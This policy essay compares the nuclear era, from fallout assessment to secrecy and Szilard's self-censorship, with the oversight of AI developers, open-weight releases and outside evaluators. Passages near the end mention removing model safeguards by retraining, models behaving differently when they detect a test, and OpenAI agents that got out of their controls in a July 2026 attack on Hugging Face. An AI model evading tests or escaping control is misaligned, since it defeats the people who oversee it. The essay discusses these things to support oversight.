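On 31 March 1954 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, joined President Eisenhower at a press conference. According to the White House transcript, *President Eisenhower's Press and Radio Conference #33* (1954), Strauss said the yield had been "about double" the estimate. It was actually 15 megatons, two and a half times the estimate of 6. Strauss denied that the test had ever been out of control and said the islanders had seemed "well and happy" when he visited them. He attributed the fishermen's skin lesions to chemicals in the coral, though no American doctor had yet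 properly examined the men. One of the fishermen, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

The islanders were sicker than Strauss suggested. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes vomiting and diarrhoea, followed over the next weeks by skin lesions and hair loss. American doctors treated and studied the islanders under Project 4.1, whose staff could discuss its findings only with people who had a "need to know".

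The AEC waited almost a year to publish the extent of the fallout from Castle Bravo. *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (Strauss, 1955) then disclosed that the test had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that anyone living there might have needed shelter or evacuation to survive. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fall-Out* (1955), the physicist Ralph Lapp published on the subject first, using unclassified information for an article in that month's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Lapp's article may have pushed the AEC to publish, though Strauss had said in December that he hoped to release something on the subject.

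Strauss was candid about the area near an explosion, partly because Americans needed to know how to protect themselves in a war, but he was reassuring about the thin layer of fallout that tests were spreading around the world. He said the average American had received a tenth of a roentgen (a unit of radiation exposure) from all tests to date, about as much as from one chest X-ray. He also said strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bone, would have to increase "many thousand times" before anyone noticed an effect.

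The critics mostly accepted such measurements. They disagreed about what the figures implied. Suppose that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. The expected number of deaths is then

N = P × d × r

where P is the number of people exposed, d is the average dose and r is the risk of death per unit of dose. Take 160 million Americans, a dose of 0.1 roentgen and, purely for illustration, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per roentgen. Each person's chance of dying is 1 in 100,000, which a doctor could fairly call negligible, but the country as a whole can expect 1,600 deaths. Nobody could pick out those deaths among the ordinary cancers. If, on the other hand, doses below some threshold do no harm, the number may be zero. The AEC usually talked about the risk to one person and its critics about the total, so each could accuse the other of misleading the public with correct figures.

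### Two expert committees

After Castle Bravo, several American scientific bodies asked for an outside study. The National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, used money from the Rockefeller Foundation to convene about a hundred scientists. In a draft press release, the National Academy of Sciences (1956) called the resulting reports "private and independent" but acknowledged that the AEC and the Department of Defense had cooperated.

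The Academy's geneticists concluded that any radiation reaching the reproductive cells can cause mutations, and that nearly all mutations with visible effects are harmful. They recommended that people receive no more than 10 roentgens of man-made radiation on average by age 30. Americans were already getting about 3 from medical X-rays. Fallout would add about 0.1 over 30 years if testing continued at the same rate, so the Academy told the public that tests had not raised radiation to dangerous levels.

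That July, Strauss sent the president's disarmament adviser an analysis of the study. In it, the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) called the study "totally reassuring as regards nuclear weapons testing" and noted that it contained no major data new to the agency. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, had told the committees to leave out nuclear war because he could not define such a war. Shields Warren, who chaired the committee on disease, had run the commission's division of biology and medicine until 1952.

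The study was still more than an endorsement. In 1955, the AEC had told the public that there was a "wide range of admissible opinion" about genetic harm. A year later, its own staff had to report that no dose was genetically safe (Hirsch, 1956, *AEC Staff Report on NAS Radiation Study*). Critics of testing could quote that for years. Some people think the geneticists overstated the danger. In *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, Calabrese and Giordano (2022) use panel members' letters to argue that someone outside the panel wrote its report to the public. Calabrese, a toxicologist, has long disputed the assumption that harm is proportional to dose at very low doses, although regulators still rely on it.

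The UN General Assembly created the second committee, UNSCEAR, in December 1955. It was hardly independent when judged by the five questions. Fifteen governments chose the members, and the American representative was again Shields Warren. The United States supported the committee partly because it hoped a sober scientific body would quiet demands for a test ban.

The first report of the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, in August 1958, was less comforting than the statements of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The committee found that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic damage and perhaps other illness. It also listed ending contamination from nuclear explosions among the steps that would benefit human health. The Soviet Union wanted an explicit call to stop testing, but the majority thought this went beyond the committee's scientific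 role. A committee whose members aren't independent can still be credible if they answer to opposing sides. Every member of this one answered to a government, but the governments were rivals, so it was difficult for any member to get a figure that suited their own government past the others.

### Pauling's petition and the baby teeth of St. Louis

Unlike UNSCEAR, Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, combined his assessment with a demand. His petition stated that every increase in radiation damages human health and called for an international agreement to end nuclear tests. In January 1958 he presented it to the United Nations with more than 9,000 scientists' signatures. Edward Teller replied that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous to a person as being an ounce overweight. By the formula above, both men could be right. The signatures were evidence of how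 many scientists were worried, but few signers had studied radiation, and counting them could not settle how harmful a small dose was.

In April 1958, scientists and other residents founded the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, which collected new measurements. Strontium behaves chemically like calcium. The committee explained in its booklet *Baby Tooth Survey* that strontium-90 passes from soil into grass, from grass into cows, and from their milk into children's bones and teeth. A baby tooth forms before birth and in infancy and falls out years later, so it preserves a record of the strontium in a child's early diet.

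The survey began that December under Louise Reiss, a physician. Schools, churches and scout groups helped volunteers collect teeth, which families sent in with details of where and when the child was born. The survey collected almost 15,000 teeth in the first year and almost 300,000 by 1970, according to the Becker Medical Library at Washington University. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the US Public Health Service paid for a laboratory, which opened in 1961 and used steel from an old battleship to shield its radiation counter.

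Strontium-90 in the teeth increased about a hundredfold between children born in 1945 and those born in 1965, and it rose and fell with the pace of testing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* gives a fiftyfold increase between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963. The survey could establish that fallout was entering children's bodies, but it could not show how many children were harmed. It did not follow them to see who became ill, as the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* points out.

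The AEC had been measuring strontium-90 in human bones since 1953, in a programme called Project Sunshine that it initially kept secret. The St. Louis group started later, but anyone could follow its work, and thousands of families had contributed to the evidence.

| Assessor | Employer | Money | Data | Questions | Power to stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC | AEC | AEC | Its own, partly secret | AEC | AEC |
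| Nishiwaki and Kimura | Japanese universities | Universities and donors | Ash from the boat | The scientists | No American agency |
| National Academy | Mostly universities, some government agencies | Rockefeller Foundation | Fallout data largely from the AEC | The Academy, which left out war | The Academy |
| UNSCEAR | Institutions in 15 countries | The UN and governments | Governments' measurements | UN General Assembly | The committee |
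| St. Louis survey | Universities and a citizens' group | Public Health Service and donors | Donated teeth | The citizens' group | The citizens' group |

The Japanese scientists and the St. Louis group gave the public facts that the AEC had not given it, and both had their own samples. The St. Louis group used federal money, though not the AEC's. The Academy had private money but relied largely on the AEC's fallout measurements, and it mostly agreed with the AEC on testing. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that control of the data mattered more than the source of the funds.

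### How far the scientists caused the 1963 treaty

The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) makes the strongest claim about the tooth survey, that it "ultimately persuaded" President Kennedy to sign the test ban. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) claim only that the survey played an important role in ratification. Louise Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, presented the survey's results to the Senate in 1963.

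Part of the popular story is wrong, because the fiftyfold increase cannot have influenced a treaty signed in August 1963. Children lose their first teeth at about six, so the teeth of children born in 1963 could not reach the laboratory until about 1969. When the treaty was signed, the laboratory could report only on children born before about 1958, who had taken in much less strontium.

There is better evidence that public alarm about fallout mattered. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to testing a month after Castle Bravo, and the Eisenhower administration briefly considered one. When Kennedy presented the treaty on television in July 1963, he spoke of children with leukaemia and bone cancer. Some of this alarm came more from the accident itself than from anyone's assessment of it. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told Distillations, a history of science magazine,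 that Castle Bravo made people realise they could meet contamination in their food, water and air.

Diplomats had other reasons for wanting a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet governments. Each had just finished a large series of tests, and both hoped to make it harder for other countries to build the bomb. They could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would require, so they settled for banning tests that each could detect from abroad. Those tests also spread the most fallout, so the treaty's terms fit either explanation.

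The timing suggests that diplomats did more than scientists to end Soviet and American open-air testing in 1963. Scientists had been warning the public about fallout since the mid-1950s, yet the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 after a three-year pause, and the United States soon followed. By 1963 relations between the two governments had changed, while the scientists' warnings were much the same. Probably the scientists made open-air testing politically harder to continue, and the diplomats determined when it would stop.

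The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, but the later tests were all underground. Alvarez and Mangano call the treaty the first global environmental agreement but accept that it did not slow the nuclear build-up. It solved the problem of fallout, which the scientists had measured, but much of the public then lost interest in the arms race, which many of the scientists had cared about more. Premise 3, that outside corrections affect policy, therefore holds for fallout but not for the weapons.

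### Dissent from inside, and what it cost

Some of the earliest warnings came from people who would fail all five questions. In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a secret report. They urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan, and predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race. Within days, a panel of four senior physicists that included Oppenheimer and Compton advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The Franck Report's forecast of an arms race was accurate, but the public could not read it until 1946, so officials could ignore it without consequence.

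After the war, many of the same scientists took their case to the public. They helped to defeat a bill that would have given the army a large say over atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress instead created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). But the AEC was responsible for both building nuclear weapons and judging their safety.

The AEC could take away an adviser's security clearance, as it did to Oppenheimer in 1954. On 12 April, twelve days after Strauss had reassured the press about Castle Bravo, an AEC board began hearings on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk. Most charges concerned his earlier communist associations, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. In June the commissioners voted 4 to 1 to withdraw his clearance. He kept his post at Princeton and could still speak, but he lost access to the secret information on which his advice depended. The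 US Secretary of Energy annulled the decision in December 2022 because the process had been unfair.

The Appendix overstates the danger when it claims that any scientist who questioned the tests in the late 1950s risked the same fate. A Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling in 1960 and demanded the names of people who had collected signatures, but he refused and went unpunished, and he later won the Nobel Peace Prize. Scientists without a clearance had none to lose, and penalties fell most heavily on people who needed something from the AEC, who were often the most knowledgeable.

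### An outsider who was wrong

In 1969 Ernest Sternglass, a radiation physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, claimed that fallout had killed about 400,000 American infants and fetuses. He did well on all five questions. He worked at a university, used public statistics, chose his own subject and published freely.

Infant mortality in the United States had fallen steadily until about 1950 and more slowly afterwards. Sternglass extended the earlier trend and blamed strontium-90 for the gap between it and the actual death rate. But there was no reason to expect the earlier trend to continue, because antibiotics and better hospital care had saved many infants in the 1940s and could not produce the same gains twice. Arthur Tamplin, who worked for the AEC's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, used what was known about radiation doses to estimate the deaths and got about 4,000 at most,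 a hundredth of Sternglass's figure.

Tamplin, an employee of the bomb programme, corrected an outsider, which is the opposite of what premise 2 suggests would happen. AEC officials liked his criticism but asked him to leave his own estimate out of the article because 4,000 deaths was still an embarrassing number, and he refused.

Tamplin and his colleague John Gofman, a physician and chemist who had set up Livermore's biomedical division for the AEC, then examined the legal limit on public exposure to radiation. They calculated that if every American received the permitted dose, there would be 16,000 extra cancer deaths a year, and later doubled the figure. They asked for a limit ten times stricter. The AEC objected, correctly, that hardly anyone received close to the permitted dose. The laboratory took away most of Tamplin's staff, and Gofman lost his research money and left in 1973.

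In 1972 another committee of the National Academy made the same assumption and estimated 3,000 to 15,000 deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. Gofman and Tamplin had probably overestimated the number, but the committee agreed with them that the limit was needlessly high. The AEC employed Gofman and Tamplin, and they came much closer to the truth than Sternglass did.

Independence therefore does not guarantee accuracy, but it lets readers look for ordinary mistakes without also having to wonder what the builders removed from the assessment. Sternglass's mistake was easy to find because he had used public data and explained his method. Readers of an AEC statement could not tell whether another scientist in Tamplin's position had agreed to leave out a number.

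### Money and questions

Governments and arms companies rarely need to censor anyone if they pay for most of the research. In *No such thing as a free donation*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) investigated whether leading foreign policy think tanks took money from companies that make nuclear weapons and governments that rely on them, and interviewed people about the funding's effects. According to Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023), they found that conflicts of interest were widespread and that funders influenced what analysts wrote.

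Interviews cannot easily show whether money changes analysts' minds or whether funders choose analysts who already agree with them. Either way, the field as a whole will have too little work that funders dislike. In *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas recommend, as a first step, that think tanks disclose their funders. Disclosure helps readers discount biased studies but does not provide funding for the missing work.

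Charitable funding has been an unreliable alternative. The Wilson Center notes that several large foundations, including MacArthur and Hewlett, stopped funding work on nuclear risk because they saw no measurable progress on policy. They judged research by whether governments acted on it, which does not show whether the research was accurate.

In AI, the evidence is clearest on who chooses the research questions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by the economist Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure and colleagues, compared safety research from five large AI companies and six American universities. The companies concentrated increasingly on testing and aligning models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people use them, such as bias. This does not show that any of the companies' results are wrong, but accurate research can still leave out an important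 hazard. The National Academy's study, which reassured people about the hazards it covered, left out nuclear war.

Donors can have conflicts of interest too. Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, is also a major funder of AI safety research. He may well want honest answers, as the Rockefeller Foundation presumably did, but readers should know about both roles.

### The five questions applied to AI

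A developer that tests its own model fails all five questions, but its results may still be right, as the physicists' calculation about the air was.

Outside evaluators are more independent in some respects than in others. METR, a non-profit organisation in California that measures what AI models can do, has its own staff and says that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access. When it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. It added that this was not true of its other published reports. OpenAI could have blocked an unfavourable report, though readers cannot know whether it would have. An evaluator paid by the developer would have a further reason to avoid offending it, since the evaluator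 would want the next contract. Evaluators embedded in a company would see more but might depend on it more (see "Bodies that would test, inspect and investigate AI developers").

Outsiders can occasionally get evidence without permission. Hugging Face could report the attack of July 2026 because it happened on the company's own computers, much as the Japanese scientists could analyse fallout from Castle Bravo because the ash landed on a Japanese boat. Both disclosures depended on an accident that had already harmed somebody. An assessment meant to prevent such accidents needs access beforehand, which at present only the developer can give.

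Many of the scientists who know AI best work, or have worked, for its developers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Like Rotblat, he took his expertise with him, but an expert who leaves gradually loses touch with the newest systems. Committees that excluded everyone with a post in industry would lose much of the relevant knowledge, so they have to limit and disclose such ties. The UN's scientific panel on AI also faces this problem (see "Scientific panels that review the evidence on AI risk").

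Employees who speak out also need protection. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has prohibited large developers from retaliating against employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The law would help someone dismissed for such a report, but it may do less for people in Tamplin's position, who keep their jobs but lose their staff, because an employer can usually give another reason for the cuts.

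## Open access to knowledge and the case for secrecy

Independent assessors need facts about a technology, but its builders can often give a good reason for keeping some of those facts secret, because enemies and criminals can read whatever critics can. One way around this problem is to distinguish facts about what a technology may do to people, such as how far fallout travels, from facts someone would need to build it, such as the arrangement of parts inside a bomb. If the two can be separated cleanly, a government can publish everything about the danger and keep only the building instructions secret.

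Research into a weapon's harm can also reveal how the weapon works. Scientists first studied the ash from the Castle Bravo nuclear test to find out what had made the fishermen ill, and Joseph Rotblat later learned from it how the bomb worked.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In 1934, more than four years before the discovery of fission, Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the idea of a chain reaction, and he persuaded the British government to keep it secret. The next year he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien and suspected that Szilard wanted the patent for money.

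News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. Whether it could power a bomb depended largely on how many neutrons each fission releases. If a fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction f of them go on to split other nuclei, each generation of fissions is larger than the last by a factor of

k = ν × f

The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below. If each fission releases two neutrons, more than half of them must split another nucleus for the reaction to grow. If each releases three and a half, about 29% is enough. Physicists needed to know the number of neutrons per fission both to judge whether atomic bombs were a real danger and to design a reactor.

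Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the possibility of a chain reaction quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" As Szilard remembered it, Fermi considered the possibility remote, by which he meant about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem, and said he would cable if American physicists agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so in March the French team published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing but had asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold back their papers. On 31 March a friend of Szilard's cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but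 the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

Two prominent British physicists promised their support, but Joliot refused. He believed in scientific openness, and his team doubted that every laboratory would keep to a secrecy pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. If others published first, the French might lose funding for their work on nuclear power. They had also learned of an American press report that seemed to have given the secret away, though it actually described neutrons that emerge seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction.

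On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so their paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is. It prompted the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government and German physicists to write to the War Office and the education ministry in Berlin. Official research followed in both countries. Thomson did what people now want independent assessors to do, but he could not have done it if he had been the only one to read the paper.

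### The graphite measurement

According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history, self-censorship largely collapsed when Joliot refused to take part. American physicists revived it in 1940, with more success.

The scientists had little help from the government in keeping their work secret. At a meeting in April, an admiral suggested that they censor themselves if they thought it necessary. Szilard had already withheld a paper in which he calculated that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work. He also used the paper as a threat, by having Einstein tell the White House that it would be published unless somebody stopped it.

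That spring Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and graphite, a form of carbon, proved suitable. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but George Pegram, the dean of Columbia's graduate school, sided with Szilard. Later that year German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to heavy water but never obtained enough of it. Weart judged that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

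In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it, and he agreed to delay publication. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they had not seen its connection to fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee to read papers on fission before journals printed them. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates, so that their authors would not lose credit. Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that the results of Glenn Seaborg's group, which discovered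 plutonium that winter, also stayed unpublished until after the war.

How much all this achieved is uncertain. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, studied Szilard's campaign for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. She concluded, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His other efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may not have mattered much, because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, but German secrecy hid this decision from the Americans, who carried on racing.

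The graphite figure was useful almost entirely for building a bomb. It could save a rival a difficult experiment, but the public could have understood the danger of atomic bombs without it. The case for secrecy is strongest for facts like this one and much weaker for the number of neutrons released per fission, which a government had to know before it could tell whether there was any danger.

### What the American government published and what it kept back

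On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the War Department released an official history of the bomb project by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on it. Smyth argued in his preface that citizens could decide nuclear policy wisely only if they were informed. The Smyth Report explained the physics of fission and outlined the ways of producing plutonium and separating uranium, but it left out the design of the bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that it gave away nothing important. Some scientists close to the project disagreed because a rival could learn from it which methods had worked. A Russian translation was in print by early 1946.

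The report contained little about what radiation does to people, and the American occupation authorities in Japan censored accounts of radiation sickness. In the first months after the war, the public could therefore read more about how to make the material for a bomb than about how the bomb made survivors ill. The distinction between the two kinds of knowledge would justify the opposite, with more openness about radiation's effects on people than about how to make bomb material.

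Congress made secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of material for them, and the use of that material to generate power. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home, and stays classified until officials release it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study discussed below, notes that the rule also covers university researchers. Congress revised the act in 1954, adding weapon design to the category and letting more information reach industry.

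Congress did not exempt information about the hazards of nuclear weapons from secrecy. Data on the "use" of weapons could include their effects, so officials could legally withhold information about those effects. They sometimes did so without a military reason. In an April 1947 memorandum, the AEC told staff to classify documents about experiments on people that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". LA-602's finding that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere also stayed secret, although it would have reassured people.

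The secrets reached the Soviet Union, the government the United States most wanted to keep them from. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed that design closely. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) applies this to a plan sometimes proposed for AI, in which a leading developer keeps its methods secret and does most of its safety work just before it builds a very powerful system. By Hatz's account, Ord rejects the plan because important ideas would leak even with security as strict as that at Los Alamos. Rival teams would therefore stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for safety.

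Historians often say that spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so perfect secrecy might have delayed the Soviet bomb by that long. But perfect secrecy is hard to achieve, and pursuing it has drawbacks. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study written on a Stanford fellowship, warns that measures against spies may backfire if they drive scientists away from the more conscientious projects.

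Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, examined the failed negotiations over the bomb in the 1940s and concluded that secrecy is likely to play an important and perhaps harmful role. According to Hatz, they describe secrecy harming both deliberation inside a government and the trust needed to cooperate with others. President Truman's experience illustrates the first harm. In April 1947, the AEC's commissioners briefed him on how few usable bombs the country had. They left the number out of their written report and told him in person, and he was visibly shocked. American diplomats had spent the previous year negotiating over the arsenal, though almost none of them knew its size.

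Secrecy can also weaken supervision within an organization. *Secret Innovation*, an article on Cold War research, uses a theoretical model to argue that researchers may exploit secrecy even when they have exactly the same goals as their managers. In this model, managers may not monitor a secret project even if monitoring costs nothing. One of the article's examples is MKULTRA, the CIA's mind-control program. An AI developer that hides a project from most of its staff may lose some internal criticism as well as external criticism.

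### Bohr's open world

In 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with Szilard's plan for secrecy but doubted that physicists could keep important results from military experts. After joining the Allied project in 1943, he came to think that secrecy was itself a danger. In 1944 he tried to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet government about the bomb before they used it. They refused, and agreed to have him watched in case he leaked information to the Russians.

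Bohr made his argument public in an open letter to the United Nations in June 1950. He argued that a monopoly on nuclear weapons would be temporary because any advanced country could discover the same physics. While it lasted, other countries would fear what they could not see and arm themselves against it. In his view, no agreement to limit the weapons could work unless each country could find out what the others were doing, which would require them all to open their laboratories and factories. He therefore called for an "open world", with free access to information and free movement between countries, and wanted the nations with the most to reveal to make the first offer.

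The obvious objection to Bohr's proposal is that openness is dangerous if only one side practises it. Stalin's government was not going to open its laboratories, and Fuchs had been convicted of espionage three months before Bohr's letter. The Korean War began about two weeks after the letter, which few governments paid much attention to. But Bohr was asking for far more openness than independent assessment requires. A scientist who wants to know how fallout affects children needs much less of it than rival states need before they can trust each other to disarm.

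### Counting weapons without secret information

Researchers now at the Federation of American Scientists have shown how much outsiders can find out about a dangerous technology without learning how to build it. Since 1987 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published their Nuclear Notebook, which estimates how many warheads each country has. They work from satellite images, budget documents, official statements and treaty declarations. When the US government declassified the size of its stockpile in 2010, the figure was 5,113 warheads, only 87 away from the federation's estimate the year before.

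Specialists routinely use these figures. Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, took his warhead numbers from the Notebook when he told American physicists that the world's total was rising for the first time since the Cold War. The count helps people judge the danger of nuclear war but doesn't help anyone make a warhead, so the two kinds of knowledge are separate in this case.

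The method depends on physical evidence that outsiders can see, such as missile silos and bombers, and AI leaves less of it. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture does not show what a model inside it can do.

### The Progressive case and whether AI research could be classified

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had worked out the basic design from public sources, factory tours and interviews. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, forbade publication because he found "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate the subject.

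Warren drew the same distinction between a weapon's hazards and its construction, and his view of what voters need to know is convincing. In practice, secrecy could not maintain that distinction, because an outsider had already learned about the weapon's construction through persistent library research. In September a small Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No country or group is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from it. A design is not much use without plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments control closely.

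Mark and Scher use this case to consider whether Congress could make AI research born secret as well. They think the policy is sound but difficult to defend in court. Scher works at MIRI, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The two find no existing law that lets an agency classify such research, so Congress would have to pass one. Courts would then treat an order not to publish as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place, which they presume is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed newspapers to print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the test that emerged was whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

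The Progressive ruling is weak support for passing that test because no higher court reviewed it. Mark and Scher add that judges in 1979 had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do, while AI had no comparable demonstration as of September 2025. A government lawyer could now cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but a break-in at one company is far less serious than irreparable damage to a nation.

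Mark and Scher expect the law to treat different parts of an AI system differently. The constitutional protection of speech probably covers training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with each other. A model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, are instructions to a machine, so they are probably not protected. Mark and Scher rely on a case from the 1990s in which courts protected the published source code of an encryption program as speech. The government could therefore restrict the release of a finished model more easily than the publication of a research paper. But an ordinary new regulation may go through two official reviews of up to 90 days each, with a public comment period in between, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development.

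Mark and Scher note that no terrorist group is known to have a nuclear weapon and cite this as possible evidence that the Atomic Energy Act worked, though they concede that its effect may be indirect. Control of uranium and plutonium explains the absence of terrorist weapons at least as well. The Act is also a risky model. If Congress classified all data on the design and use of advanced AI, a test showing that a model could help to make a biological weapon would be secret from the moment it was produced, as would a report that a model had escaped its controls. Such a law would need an explicit exemption for knowledge of the hazard, which Congress did not include in the 1946 Act.

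### Why releasing a model cannot be undone

The case for secrecy is in one respect stronger for AI than it was for the bomb. A bomb design is useless without plutonium, but anyone who downloads a model's weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. Several developers publish the weights of their models, known as "open-weight" models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall published weights, because anyone may have copied them. Users can also remove a model's safeguards at little cost by training it further, and sometimes weaken them by accident. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people connected with the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

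A developer that withholds a dangerous method or model this year can still release it next year, but one that releases it cannot take it back. This is a good reason to wait when the size of the danger is uncertain, but some uncertainty always remains, so by itself it would justify waiting forever. Breit's plan to publish the withheld papers later was a sensible answer to this problem, and an AI developer could similarly commit to a date or a test after which it would publish.

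Open weights help assessment because anyone can retrain the model, examine its internal workings and publish the results without asking permission. Researchers who study one have their own sample, as the Japanese scientists did with the ash. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, and they were still behind in September 2026. Findings about them may therefore not apply to the newest closed systems, which people worry about most.

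Özcan and colleagues propose a graded system in which developers open each model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could remain open to everyone. For a model that crosses a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, developers could let vetted researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that never gives them a copy. A few models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements. Technical safeguards that survive retraining could eventually allow more openness, but the methods are at an early stage.

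A vetted researcher can leak a file, and the leak is as permanent as a public release. A sandbox is safer, although a developer that runs it may be able to watch what its critics are testing. Restricting access also works only if most developers do it. In 2025 Anthropic withheld the weights of Claude Opus 4 and warned that the model might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the weights of R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure that danger, so R1 was not necessarily as risky. But one company's caution achieves little if another publishes something equivalent, as Szilard found in 1939.

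### What an outside assessor would need to see

Independent assessment can work before the argument over open weights is settled. Assessors need access, but the public does not need the same access as long as assessors can publish their conclusions. The table lists four things assessors would examine and a possible division between what they publish and what they keep confidential.

| What assessors examine | What they could learn | What they could publish | What they could keep confidential |
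|---|---|---|---|
| The models | What a system can do, including after somebody removes its safeguards | Dangerous abilities found, and how certain the finding is | Weights, and prompts that draw out dangerous help |
| The developer's test results | Whether the developer released only the reassuring ones | Scores, numbers of attempts and failed tests | Transcripts containing instructions for weapons or attacks |
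| Training information | Whether the model had already seen the test questions, and which behaviour the developer rewarded | Broad types of data, computing power and known faults | Code and methods that would help a rival |
| Internal incident records | How often controls failed, and how close a failure came to doing harm | Date, cause, severity and response | Security flaws that nobody has yet repaired, and personal details |

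Assessors can be given several levels of access to a model. An assessor who can only send it questions, as a customer does, may learn mostly how well it refuses harmful requests. With a version that has no safeguards, the assessor can measure what someone who stole the model could do with it. Retraining the model can show whether abilities that seem absent are hidden. With the weights and a record of the model's internal activity, the assessor can look for signs that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. All of this can be done on the developer's computers, so the assessor does not need to take a copy away.

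Even with good access to a model, assessors also need the incident records. Hugging Face could see what OpenAI's agents had done on its own computers in July 2026, but OpenAI had the evidence of how they had got out. The section "Bodies that would test, inspect and investigate AI developers" covers whether a government can compel a developer to hand over such evidence.

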